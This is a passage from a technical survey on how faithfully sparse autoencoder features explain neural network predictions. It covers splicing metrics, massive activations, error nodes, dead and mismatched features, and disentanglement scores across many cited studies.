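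Results also differed greatly among the 16 types included in the average. The attributes identified 99 percent of the images that the classifier labelled as home or hotel, but none for seven of the other types. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that this is partly because some types are much more common than others in the photographs.

The bird results are more surprising. A bottleneck model predicts from named concepts by design, yet true labels for those concepts explained less than a third of its final predictions. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, the model seems to depend on the exact fractional values of its concept predictions, which yes-or-no labels don't contain.

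When the attributes in ELUDE explain only a small share of a prediction, the rest may still include concepts that people can name. With four unlabelled features for the 16 types of scene, one feature responded most to castle-like buildings and another had people eating at one extreme. Someone could label these concepts and add them to the attributes. The share explained also depends on the surrogate. If a classifier responds to a bed only when there is no sink, a sum of separate attributes can't express this, so the part it misses counts as unexplained even though both attributes are on the list.

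### Splicing features into a language model

Sparse autoencoders for language models usually work on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The later layers then transform the stream in nonlinear ways, so there is no exact sum of contributions to the output. Splicing gets around this. Researchers run the model up to the chosen layer, replace h with ĥ, let the remaining layers run as usual and compare the predictions. Three measures are common:

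- Variance explained is 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²), where h̄ is the average activation. It requires no splicing, because it compares only activations.
- Added loss is the increase in the model's average value of −log p, where p is the probability of the token that actually came next.
- KL divergence compares the probabilities of all tokens before and after splicing.

Only the KL divergence covers the full prediction. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two other tokens 0.4 and 0.1. If splicing swaps the probabilities of those two other tokens, the added loss is zero, but the KL divergence is about 0.42 nats.

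Raw values of added loss are hard to judge, so early papers often converted them into "loss recovered", a scale on which the original model scores 100 percent and a model with its activations replaced by zeros scores 0 percent. This scale can be misleading because zeroing the residual stream ruins a model, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, showed this with a GPT-4 SAE that had 16 million features and recovered 98.2 percent of the loss. If the original loss were 2 and the zeroed loss 12, that recovery would still leave an added loss of 0.18, which would lower the typical probability of the correct token by about 16 percent.

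Gao and colleagues preferred to measure the spliced model's loss by the computing power needed to train a model to the same loss. For GPT-4 with their SAE, this was 10 percent of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-4. By this standard, the features left out most of the improvement from the last 90 percent of pretraining. The figure is from 2024 and describes one SAE at one layer, but it is still a reason to be cautious about percentages that rely on a very weak baseline.

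More recent measurements cover many layers. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen3, a family of language models from Alibaba. They placed the SAEs in the residual stream and at the outputs of the attention sublayers, which move information between tokens, and the MLP sublayers, which process each token separately.

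In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the SAEs in the residual stream and at the MLP outputs preserved predictions best in the first two layers and much worse in the next few, then gradually improved in later layers. Allowing more active features per token generally reduced the added loss but had little effect on variance explained.

In the 4-billion-parameter model, the two measures ranked the SAEs differently. SAEs at the attention outputs explained more variance than those at the MLP outputs of the middle layers, but splicing in the attention SAEs damaged the predictions more. He et al. suggest that information about relations between tokens is more spread out and harder to recover. The comparison needs care because sublayers' outputs may make up different shares of the residual stream, and the same percentage of error matters more where the share is larger. Still, the result resembles the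 comparison of FACE and ICE, where the better reconstruction also came with worse predictions.

### What the remainder contains

Even a much larger dictionary may not capture the whole remainder. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error fell smoothly as they added features, but a curve that levelled off above zero fitted the results better than one that fell to zero. This suggests that the remainder contains more than features the dictionary had no room for. One explanation they considered was that activations contain unstructured noise, which sparse features can't capture efficiently.

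Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the remainder in SAEs for the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models. They looked for a fixed matrix B that predicts the remainder from the original activation, e ≈ B·h. In the car and truck example, the remainder is always the third axis, so B can copy that axis and discard the others. A feature missing from the dictionary can leave a remainder that is predictable in this way.

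Depending on the SAE, the best matrix explained 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the remainder. The remainder's size was easier to predict, with a linear formula explaining 70 to 95 percent of the variance in its squared length for most SAEs. SAEs of different sizes also tended to fail on the same tokens. The errors are therefore far from random, and a user can expect them to concentrate on particular tokens.

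Engels and colleagues call the part that B can't predict the nonlinear error. In the middle layers, its size stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active features per token was fixed. They propose that the features a larger dictionary would add are mostly in the linear part. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part reconstructed its data less well, and its features were harder to interpret.

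The nonlinear part still affects the output. When Engels and colleagues put each part of the error into the model separately, both parts raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size. They reduced the nonlinear error slightly by choosing the feature strengths with a slower search for each activation, and more by predicting the error from the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers. This suggests a limit on how much a larger dictionary can help at one layer, although the evidence for very large dictionaries is extrapolated from a trend.

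Researchers have disputed whether SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size, and Engels and colleagues recount the debate. An early experiment compared each SAE reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions more, with a KL divergence about 2.2 to 4.5 times as large in the residual stream of GPT-2 small. This looked like a defect of SAEs, as if training had pushed the errors into the most damaging directions.

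Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) and Lee and Heimersheim (2024) then changed the baseline to move the activation along the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction, and the gap disappeared. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction consists mostly of directions in which activations rarely vary, and the model may hardly respond to those. Differences between real activations follow the directions that the model uses.

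The second comparison is better for judging whether SAEs have a peculiar defect, and it suggests that they don't. That doesn't help much if someone wants to explain a prediction, because if SAE errors do as much damage as a shift towards another real activation, they probably affect information that the model uses. Testing with random noise of the same size would lead a user to underestimate how much the information left out by the features matters.

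### How one dominant direction inflates the score

A reconstruction can also look nearly perfect because most of the variance is easy to rebuild. Many language models produce enormous values, known as massive activations, in a few dimensions at certain tokens. Other tokens attend to these tokens largely regardless of their content. The values are so large that a single direction can account for nearly all the variance in the activations.

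Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out what this does to the usual score. They call the variance outside the dominant direction the content variance. Let p be the dominant direction's share of all the variance. The unexplained share U is then a weighted average:

U_total = p · U_dominant + (1 − p) · U_content

SAEs rebuild the dominant direction almost exactly, so U_dominant is close to zero and

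U_content ≈ U_total / (1 − p)

Suppose the total variance is 1,000 units, of which 990 lie along the dominant direction. An SAE that reconstructs those 990 and misses 3 of the other 10 explains 99.7 percent of the variance, even though it loses 30 percent of the variance outside that direction.

Real cases are more extreme. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33.0 percent of the content variance unexplained. The error outside the dominant direction was about 890 times what the total score implied. Image models can have the same problem. In DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images, the dominant direction accounted for 96.2 percent of the variance between image patches, and an SAE left 1.3 percent of the total variance unexplained but 34.3 percent of the content variance.

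How badly this affects published SAEs depends on how their makers prepare the data. Delisle and Tan compared the content error with the total error for several collections. The typical ratio was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, but only 1.02 to 1.05 for the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2. For *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, it was 98.8. That number is misleading on its own because its makers left out extreme activations during training. When Delisle and Tan removed about 0.8 percent of the activations in the layers they tested, the ratio fell to about 1.03.

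He and colleagues also measure variance against a baseline of the average activation, so a dominant direction could inflate their scores too. This might be one reason extra active features made so little difference to variance explained. Delisle and Tan did not test those SAEs.

The dominant direction also distorts the ranking of features. To measure a feature's importance, Delisle and Tan set it to zero and recorded how much the model's loss rose. They then retrained the SAEs from different random starting points. In the five most affected models, 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

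An SAE can build the dominant direction out of several features that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel. There are endless ways to arrange this, so each run ends up with a different set of features. Removing one feature upsets the cancellation. When Delisle and Tan removed only the feature's component outside the dominant direction, this still did 88 to 100 percent of the damage of removing the whole feature. A feature can therefore look vital to the prediction because of how the SAE happened to divide one direction, even if it doesn't correspond to anything the model uses as a unit.

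Delisle and Tan correct for the dominant direction by subtracting it before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. The content error fell by 33.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5 percent in the other models. With the same number of active features, splicing in the SAE's reconstruction also did up to 44 percent less damage to predictions. For an existing SAE, excluding features that align with the dominant direction from the ranking makes the top features more reproducible but does not improve the reconstruction.

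Qwen-2.5-7B may ignore some of the content variance that the SAE loses, so we can't conclude that 33 percent of its prediction is missing. The dominant direction also matters to the model, which is why Delisle and Tan put it back before running the later layers. But the finding makes a score of 99.96 percent nearly useless as evidence that an explanation is complete. Added loss and KL divergence don't have this particular flaw because they measure the model's output.

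### Error nodes in attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features in different layers combine to produce a prediction for one prompt. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) builds these graphs with transcoders. A transcoder uses a small number of features to predict an MLP sublayer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs an activation from itself. The transcoder's features can therefore stand in for the sublayer's computation. In Anthropic's version, a feature from one layer can also help predict the outputs of later layers.

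The transcoders' errors would build up from layer to layer, so the researchers add an error node wherever a transcoder's output differs from the real one. Each error node holds the exact difference for that prompt. The researchers also keep the original attention patterns fixed. With these additions, the graph reproduces the model's output exactly, so a comparison of outputs would give it a perfect score however poor the features were. An error node has arrows leading out of it but none leading in, because the graph does not show where its value came from.

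If the worked example were a graph, "truck" would have an arrow of strength 3 from "wheel" and one of strength 8 from an error node. To show how much of a graph depends on such nodes, *Circuit Tracing* uses two scores. The replacement score is the share of paths from the input to the output, weighted by strength, that run through features and through no error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of the arrow strength into each node that comes from features or the input, with more weight given to nodes that influence the output more.

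If two thirds of the input to "wheel" comes from the image and one third from an earlier error node, the replacement score for "truck" is 3/11 × 2/3, or about 18 percent. The completeness score is higher because it counts the well-explained part of "wheel", even though most of the truck logit comes from elsewhere. The replacement score is therefore the better measure of how much of a prediction one can trace back to the input. A good completeness score may mean only that many individual steps are mostly explained.

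Error nodes are sometimes more than a minor correction. Marks and colleagues (2025) built an earlier kind of feature graph from SAEs and measured how well it performed a task on its own. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream hurt performance much more than removing those at the MLP and attention outputs. One reason is that the residual stream holds the combined output of all earlier layers, so an error there can affect everything the model has computed up to that point.

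Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out why the model attended to one token and not another. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) included attention in their explanation of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. They used transcoders for the MLP sublayers and a similar sparse replacement for the attention sublayers. They then removed features one at a time to see how the probability of a move changed, and connected the important ones into a path. They dropped weaker features and connections to keep the diagrams readable, which can also leave out part of the prediction.

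In one of Lin and colleagues' chess positions, White could deliver checkmate with a queen move, but the model gave that move a probability of 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. They traced the checkmate's lower probability to features that gave too much weight to defending against threats connected with a pawn. The two moves' logits differ by only about 0.22, the natural logarithm of 35.8/28.8. An explanation that left out a contribution of that size could account for most of both logits and still rank the checkmate first.

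## Features the model does not use

Features that don't affect the prediction also don't affect an explanation's distance from the model. Researchers therefore look for these features by changing one feature at a time and running the rest of the model.

### Dead, idle and mismatched features

A feature can be unused for different reasons:

- A dead feature never fires, which means that its strength z is zero on every input.
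- An idle feature fires, but the output doesn't depend on its direction, like "sky" in the car and truck example.
- A mismatched feature lies along the direction of a concept but stays at zero when the concept is present.

To ablate feature i, researchers set its strength to zero and leave the other features and the remainder alone. With a linear head, the logit of class k then changes by

−zᵢ · (wₖ·dᵢ)

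Ablating a feature changes the logit by −zᵢ · (wₖ·dᵢ), which is zero if either factor is zero. The strength zᵢ is zero for dead and mismatched features, and wₖ·dᵢ is zero for idle features, so ablation alone can't distinguish idle features from the other two kinds. Steering sets the strength to a chosen value v and changes the logit by (v − zᵢ) · (wₖ·dᵢ), which can be large even if the feature never fires on its own.

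| Feature | Fires when its concept is present? | Ablation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | No, and on no other input | No change | May change the output |
| Idle | Yes | No change | No change |
| Mismatched | No, but may fire on other inputs | No change when the concept is present | Changes the output for the concept |

Ablation can underestimate a feature's importance when the rest of the model is nonlinear. Suppose a classifier outputs "vehicle" if it detects wheels or headlights. If a photograph shows both, removing either feature leaves the output unchanged, although the model uses both. Something similar may explain the results of *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies an image classifier. Suppressing any one of eight selected features across the whole image never changed the predicted class, and it lowered the correct class's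 logit by only 0.098 on average. Suppressing random features had almost no effect, so the model did use the eight selected features. The study concludes that the classifier's evidence is spread over many features and locations.

Removing features in groups can have much larger effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) removed groups of features selected for tasks that a language model learns from examples in its prompt. Accuracy fell by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, depending on the type of SAE and the task. Removing equally large groups of other features that fired about as often and as strongly had a smaller effect.

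Ablation can also overestimate a feature's importance when several features share one dominant direction and partly cancel. Delisle and Tan found that such features made up about 1 percent of the live features in their SAEs but accounted for 2 to 66 times that share of the total ablation damage. When they added an L1 penalty to the TopK loss in GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important features that recurred in another run rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, while sparsity and reconstruction error hardly changed. A large ablation effect can therefore depend on how the dictionary was trained as well as on what the model computes.

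### Why features die

Dead features are the easiest to count, and their share varies widely. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) reports results for SAEs trained with identical settings on language, image, protein and genome models. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but 72 percent were on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Within ESM3, a protein language model, the rate fell from over 80 percent in early layers to under 20 percent in later ones.

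Most of these features are dead before training starts. Write μ for the average activation and w for the weights that determine whether a feature fires. At the start of training, the feature's strength before ReLU is

w·h = w·μ + w·(h − μ)

Suppose one dimension of the activation is always close to 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A feature with a weight of −0.01 on that dimension gets about −10 from it on every input, and the other dimensions are unlikely ever to raise the total above zero. ReLU then keeps the feature's strength at zero, so the feature receives no training signal.

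Simon and colleagues measure the problem with γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the list of standard deviations. For 100,000 sample inputs, they derive that the share of features that ReLU keeps at zero from the start is

Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ(a) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a. At γ = 1 this is about one feature in 100,000. At γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, it is about 39 percent. The rate is higher still in TopK SAEs, where a feature also has to be among the k strongest on at least one input.

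Subtracting μ from the activations before training prevents most dead features. On AlphaFold3, it cut the share of features that were dead at the start from 98 percent to under 5 percent. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a similar improvement from constraining how the SAE could learn. With a dictionary of about 4,000 features, about 20 percent were dead in standard SAEs and almost none in the constrained ones. A high death rate thus reflects the training setup more than the number of concepts the model uses.

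Whether a feature counts as dead also depends on the definition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a feature that fires on fewer than 0.01 percent of inputs, and adds that the threshold should depend on the setting. This rule would count a feature for a rare concept as dead if it fired on one token in 20,000, even though it would fire 50 times in a million tokens.

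Dead features are never active, so they can't mislead anyone about a particular prediction, but they make a dictionary look larger than it is. If 70 percent of 32,000 features are dead, at most 9,600 are available, and Simon and colleagues warn that the remaining features may end up mixing concepts.

### Fewer features for the same performance

Unused features are harder to count, but comparing ordinary SAEs with end-to-end SAEs gives an idea of how much of an ordinary dictionary the output doesn't need. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained end-to-end SAEs on GPT-2 Small. They kept the L1 penalty but replaced the reconstruction error in the training loss with the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the SAE is spliced in.

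Training to match only the output moved the activations in later layers far from their original values, so the spliced model may have reached the same predictions through different computations. Training again with another random seed also gave quite different features. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a second version that also matches the activations of all later layers, which largely solved both problems. The table compares this version with ordinary SAEs that worsen predictions by a similar amount.

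| Layer | SAE | Active features per token | Live features | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Ordinary | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | End-to-end | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

The ordinary SAEs needed about twice as many active features per token as the end-to-end SAEs. They also had 2.3 times as many live features at layer 2, but only 1.3 times as many at layer 10. The end-to-end features scored at least as well on automated interpretability tests, but the end-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

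Braun and colleagues were able to identify what some of the extra features were doing. At layer 10, the ordinary SAE had 593 features in a cluster where the end-to-end SAE had only 2. These features pointed away from the dominant direction, the one with enormous values on the first token. The ordinary SAE preserved the activation's value along this direction on every token, while the end-to-end SAE preserved it well only on the first. When the researchers replaced the value on all the other tokens with values from other texts, the KL divergence was only 0.01, smaller than for any of the other 29 directions they tested. Hundreds of the ordinary SAE's features therefore partly represent a quantity that hardly affects the output. These features also point partly in other directions, and some have recognizable meanings, so this result doesn't show that all 593 are unused.

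The ordinary SAE's 11,000 additional live features at layer 6 (26,000 against the end-to-end SAE's 15,000) could still affect the output. Some of them may be narrower versions of features in the end-to-end SAE. For example, the ordinary SAE had separate features for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "despised by", while the end-to-end SAE had features that covered "by" in a broad range of contexts. The number of live features also depends on training settings, since a higher learning rate reduced it for every type of SAE with little loss of performance. The comparison does show that ordinary SAEs have separate features for many distinctions that aren't needed to reproduce the output this closely.

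### Features that match a concept but do not fire

Counting mismatched features requires knowing the direction of each concept, which nobody knows in a real model. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) therefore starts with a toy model that compresses 32 numbers, each standing for one concept, into 8 dimensions and is trained to restore them. The model learned to store the 22 most important concepts and drop the other 10.

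Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 features on the 8-dimensional activations. A good one kept 4 features active per input, and a deliberately poor one kept 13, more than the number of activation dimensions. Bal matched each stored concept to the feature with the highest absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical or opposite directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Bal then switched on one concept at a time in 500 inputs and ablated the matching feature.

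In the good SAE, ablation typically changed the output for the right concept about 169 times as much as the other outputs. But for 2 of the 22 concepts the matching feature never fired, even though the directions matched almost perfectly. In the poor SAE, this happened for 17 of the 22.

Most of the 17 features were concepts that the SAE had not recovered, although the paper's abstract describes them as having passed the usual test of recovery, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. According to the paper's results, only 11 percent of the concepts in the poor SAE passed that test, which is about 2 of 22. The paper names only one of the 17 as having passed.

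Bal later retrained both SAEs with a procedure designed to give the same result every time. The good SAE recovered all 22 concepts, but the features for 2 of them (9 percent) never fired. The poor SAE recovered 18 concepts, and the features for 3 of them (17 percent) never fired. The same nominal settings had produced a very different poor SAE the first time, so neither rate should be treated as constant.

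All the failures in the good SAE came from pairs of concepts that the model stores in opposite directions. Concepts 1 and 8 lay on a single axis, and feature 78 was the nearest to both. Suppose its direction is d and its strength is ReLU(d·h). If concept 1 is present with strength 3, the activation h is 3d and the feature fires at 3. If concept 8 is present at the same strength, h is −3d, and ReLU turns −3 into zero. Someone monitoring feature 78 would see every instance of concept 1 but miss every instance of concept 8. A better SAE would not fix this, because it would only align the feature more exactly with the axis.

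The same feature can still steer the model. Setting its strength to −3 by hand makes the decoder produce −3d, the activation for concept 8. In Bal's test, steering in this direction raised the output for concept 8 about 310 times as much as it changed the others. This shows that the direction affects the model's output, but not that the SAE ever represents concept 8 with this feature, since the encoder can never produce a negative strength.

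Bal tested only the nearest feature, so another one pointing the opposite way could fire for concept 8. In SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that features that fire often tend to form pairs pointing in opposite directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) offers an explanation. When an SAE encodes a single quantity, the best solution uses one feature if the quantity is sparse and two opposed features if it is dense. The pairs disappear if feature strengths may be negative. A matching rule that ignores signs can pick the wrong member of a pair, and checking the sign would catch the error.

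The other cause Bal identifies is competition for the k places in a TopK SAE. If k is 2 and three features have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, the SAE sets the last one to zero even if its direction matches the concept best. Bal attributes most of the 17 original cases to this. Features close to the cutoff are sensitive to rounding. On Windows, the count in the retrained poor SAE was 4 of 19 instead of 3 of 18, because one borderline case came out differently. In real models, a feature can also stay inactive because a more specific one activates in its place, which is called absorption.

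Bal then applied the audit to one layer of GPT-2 Small, using a published SAE and 83 concepts such as astronomy and beekeeping. For each concept, Bal averaged the activations over eight prompts where it was present and eight where it was absent, and used the difference as the concept's direction. Because these directions are only estimates, Bal lowered the required similarity from 0.90 to 0.5. Only 7 concepts passed, and for 1 of them the matching feature never fired.

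One in seven is 14 percent, but with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from under 1 percent to about 58 percent. The evidence that a feature never fired is also weaker here, because it comes from eight prompts instead of 500. A feature that fires on a fifth of all uses of a concept would fire on none of the eight about 17 percent of the time.

The matches were doubtful too. Ablating a matched feature typically affected the words for its own concept only 1.6 times as much as the words for the other concepts, and a single feature was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The result suggests that mismatched features may exist outside toy models, but it is almost no evidence of how common they are.

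### Detecting a concept and changing the output

A feature may respond reliably to a concept and have little to do with producing the words for it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately in Gemma 2, using 100 random features from each layer. They first multiplied each feature's direction by the model's output weights, which gives the 20 tokens that the feature would promote most if it acted on the output directly. Both scores use this list:

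- The input score is the share of the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly that also appear on the list.
- The output score measures how much steering promotes a token on the list.

For the output score, Arad and colleagues run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the feature turned up strongly. They take the highest-ranked token on the list and compute

(1 − r/V) · p

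where r is the token's rank, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is this value minus the value without steering.

High input scores were typical of features in the first half of the network, and high output scores of those in the last third. Features in between tended to score low on both. For example, a layer 8 feature that fired on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while a layer 22 feature that promoted "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. The few features that scored high on both behaved oddly when steered, such as one with "contact" at the top of its list that made the model repeat "lenses".

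About 60 percent of the features had output scores below 0.01, but features with low scores can still affect the output. When Arad and colleagues turned up the "primary" feature far enough, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from the word "primary". The feature changed the output without promoting the tokens on its list. Many features in early and middle layers probably work like this, by changing what later layers compute.

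The output score is more useful for choosing features to steer with. On AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average result from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (about 1.9 times) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (about 1.2 times). The paper's headline improvement of two to three times comes from comparing the filtered results with lower scores that an earlier study reported for SAEs, not with its own unfiltered results.

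Researchers often find features by looking for ones whose strength rises and falls with a behavior across many prompts. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested whether this method picks out the features that change the output, using GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 on tasks such as naming a country's language. In one example, Gemma 2 gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical importance test had selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403.

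Features often vary together, so a feature can predict the model's output without affecting it. Suppose two features always have the same strength on natural prompts, but the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly on those prompts, but changing it alone does nothing. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that natural prompts only show how the output varies along the directions in which their activations differ, so these prompts can't show what happens when someone pushes the activation in another direction.

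The gradient of the output supplies the missing information. If F is the log-probability of the correct answer and ∇F its gradient with respect to the activation, ablating feature i on one token changes F by approximately

−zᵢ · (dᵢ·∇F)

Guo and colleagues added this up over the tokens and averaged it over prompts. For comparison, they fitted a straight line relating each feature's strength to the output across prompts, and used its slope to predict the effect of steering. The true effect of a small amount of steering was typically only 3 to 5 percent of the predicted effect.

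For ablation, the gradient predicted the right direction of change in 91 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 percent for the slope. The slope's figure is low partly because the fitted line uses only the last token of the prompt, so it predicts no change for features that don't fire there, and Guo and colleagues count that as an error. But for pushes of five times a feature's highest observed strength, the gradient's predictions were off by more than half for most of the features the importance test had selected.

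The same data give a rough estimate of how often a feature that looks relevant has almost no effect. Of 756 feature-task pairs that the importance test had selected, 208 (about 28 percent) had an estimated ablation effect of at most a thousandth of a standard deviation. The share was 9 percent for Llama 3.1 and 32 percent for the larger Gemma model, though the Llama figure comes from only 23 pairs.

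The model may still use some of the 208 features. A feature that raises the answer's probability on some prompts and lowers it on others can have an average effect of zero, and one that only shifts probability between wrong answers would show no effect. The estimate also applies only to small changes, so it could miss features that matter when removed completely.

### Why no single rate carries over

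Estimates of the share of unused features range from almost none to a large majority, depending on what one counts as unused. Dead features range from close to zero to more than 80 percent of a dictionary. Mismatched features made up 9 to 17 percent of recovered concepts in a toy model, but there is no useful estimate for real models. Among features selected as relevant to a task, 9 to 32 percent had a negligible average effect on the correct answer, but no study here measures the share of such idle features in a whole dictionary.

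These percentages are shares of different groups, so they can't be added together. Even within one model, they depend on the layer and on how the SAE was trained. The share of dead features in ESM3 fell by more than 60 percentage points between layers, and subtracting the average activation can reduce a share of 98 percent to under 5 percent.

The share of unused features in the whole dictionary is also a poor guide to any one explanation. Even if 70 percent of the features are dead, none of them are among the few active on a given prompt. An explanation that lists the strongest features on that prompt could still consist mostly of features the model does not use, because strength alone doesn't show whether the output depends on a feature's direction.

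## Features that mix concepts and concepts spread over many features

A feature can affect the output and still have a misleading name. For example, a feature named "bed" may also respond to sofas. If a classifier instead represents beds with ten features and an explanation lists only one, the explanation names that feature correctly but includes only part of the evidence. Researchers check for both problems by comparing features with concept labels and by changing a feature to see which concepts change with it.

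### Scoring features against labels

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the simplest measure. For each concept, researchers find the single feature whose strength correlates with it most closely, and then average these correlations over all n concepts:

MCC = (1/n) · Σ ρ(best feature for concept j, concept j)

An MCC of 1 means every concept has a feature that tracks it perfectly. A low MCC shows that some concepts have no such feature, but it doesn't show why. The feature that best matches a concept might also respond to other concepts, or it might fire on only some of the cases where the concept is present.

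The DCI measures (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) separate these possibilities. Researchers train a classifier to predict each concept from all the features, and record how important each feature is for each prediction. Let pᵢⱼ be the share of feature i's importance that goes to concept j, and qᵢⱼ the share of concept j's importance that comes from feature i. Then

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ (disentanglement of feature i)

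Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ qᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ (completeness of concept j)

Iⱼ = 1 − the classifier's error on concept j (informativeness)

The base of the logarithm is the number of concepts for D and the number of features for C, so both scores run from 0 to 1. With four concepts, a feature that matters only for tense has a disentanglement score of 1. One that matters equally for tense and sentiment scores 0.5, and one that matters equally for all four scores 0.

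DCI completeness is 1 if a concept depends on a single feature. If the concept depends equally on ten features out of 1,000, the score is about 0.67, and the same ten features would score higher in a larger dictionary. DCI completeness is unrelated to the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues, which measures how much accuracy a set of concepts recovers.

| Low score | Likely problem |
|---|---|
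| Disentanglement | Features respond to several concepts |
| Completeness | Each concept is spread over several features |
| Informativeness | The features do not contain the concept |
| MCC | Any of the above |

### Disentangled features with entangled effects

All these scores describe what features respond to. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether features that score well also have separate effects on the model. They used a grammar to generate about 382,000 training sentences and labeled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. By repeating some sentences more often than others, they controlled how often positive sentiment and science occurred together in training. The two were uncorrelated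 in the test sentences.

They trained several types of SAE on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For comparison, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that learn a concept from its labels. They also included sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the difference between a model's activations on two sentences, much as some VAEs learn from pairs of images.

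The probes had the highest MCC, usually by a wide margin, until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9. The MCC of the sparse shift autoencoders stayed about the same even when two concepts always appeared together. Public SAEs, trained on large amounts of ordinary text, did about as well as the best SAEs trained on the generated sentences. Mueller and colleagues conclude that someone who already knows which concepts to look for should use a supervised method.

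The DCI scores explain the SAEs' low MCCs. Every type of SAE scored high on disentanglement and informativeness but fairly low on completeness, meaning that most features responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe's accuracy generally stopped improving after about ten features, so that many were enough to read a concept, though others may also carry traces of it.

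Given these scores, Mueller and colleagues expected that steering a concept's best feature would change only that concept. They set the feature to five times its highest observed strength, added the SAE's remainder back in, and used probes on the final layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept changed. They define a feature's selectivity as

selectivity = |change in its own concept| / Σ |changes in other concepts|

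Suppose steering a feature changes its own concept by 2.0 and three others by 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Its selectivity is 2.0/2.5 = 0.8, so it has more effect on the other concepts combined than on its own. Similarly, a concept's independence score is its change from steering its own feature, divided by the sum of its changes from steering the other concepts' features. Neither score has an upper limit.

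The table gives the average scores, with the best single result in parentheses. "Correlation" refers to the SAE's training data.

| SAE | Correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
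| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

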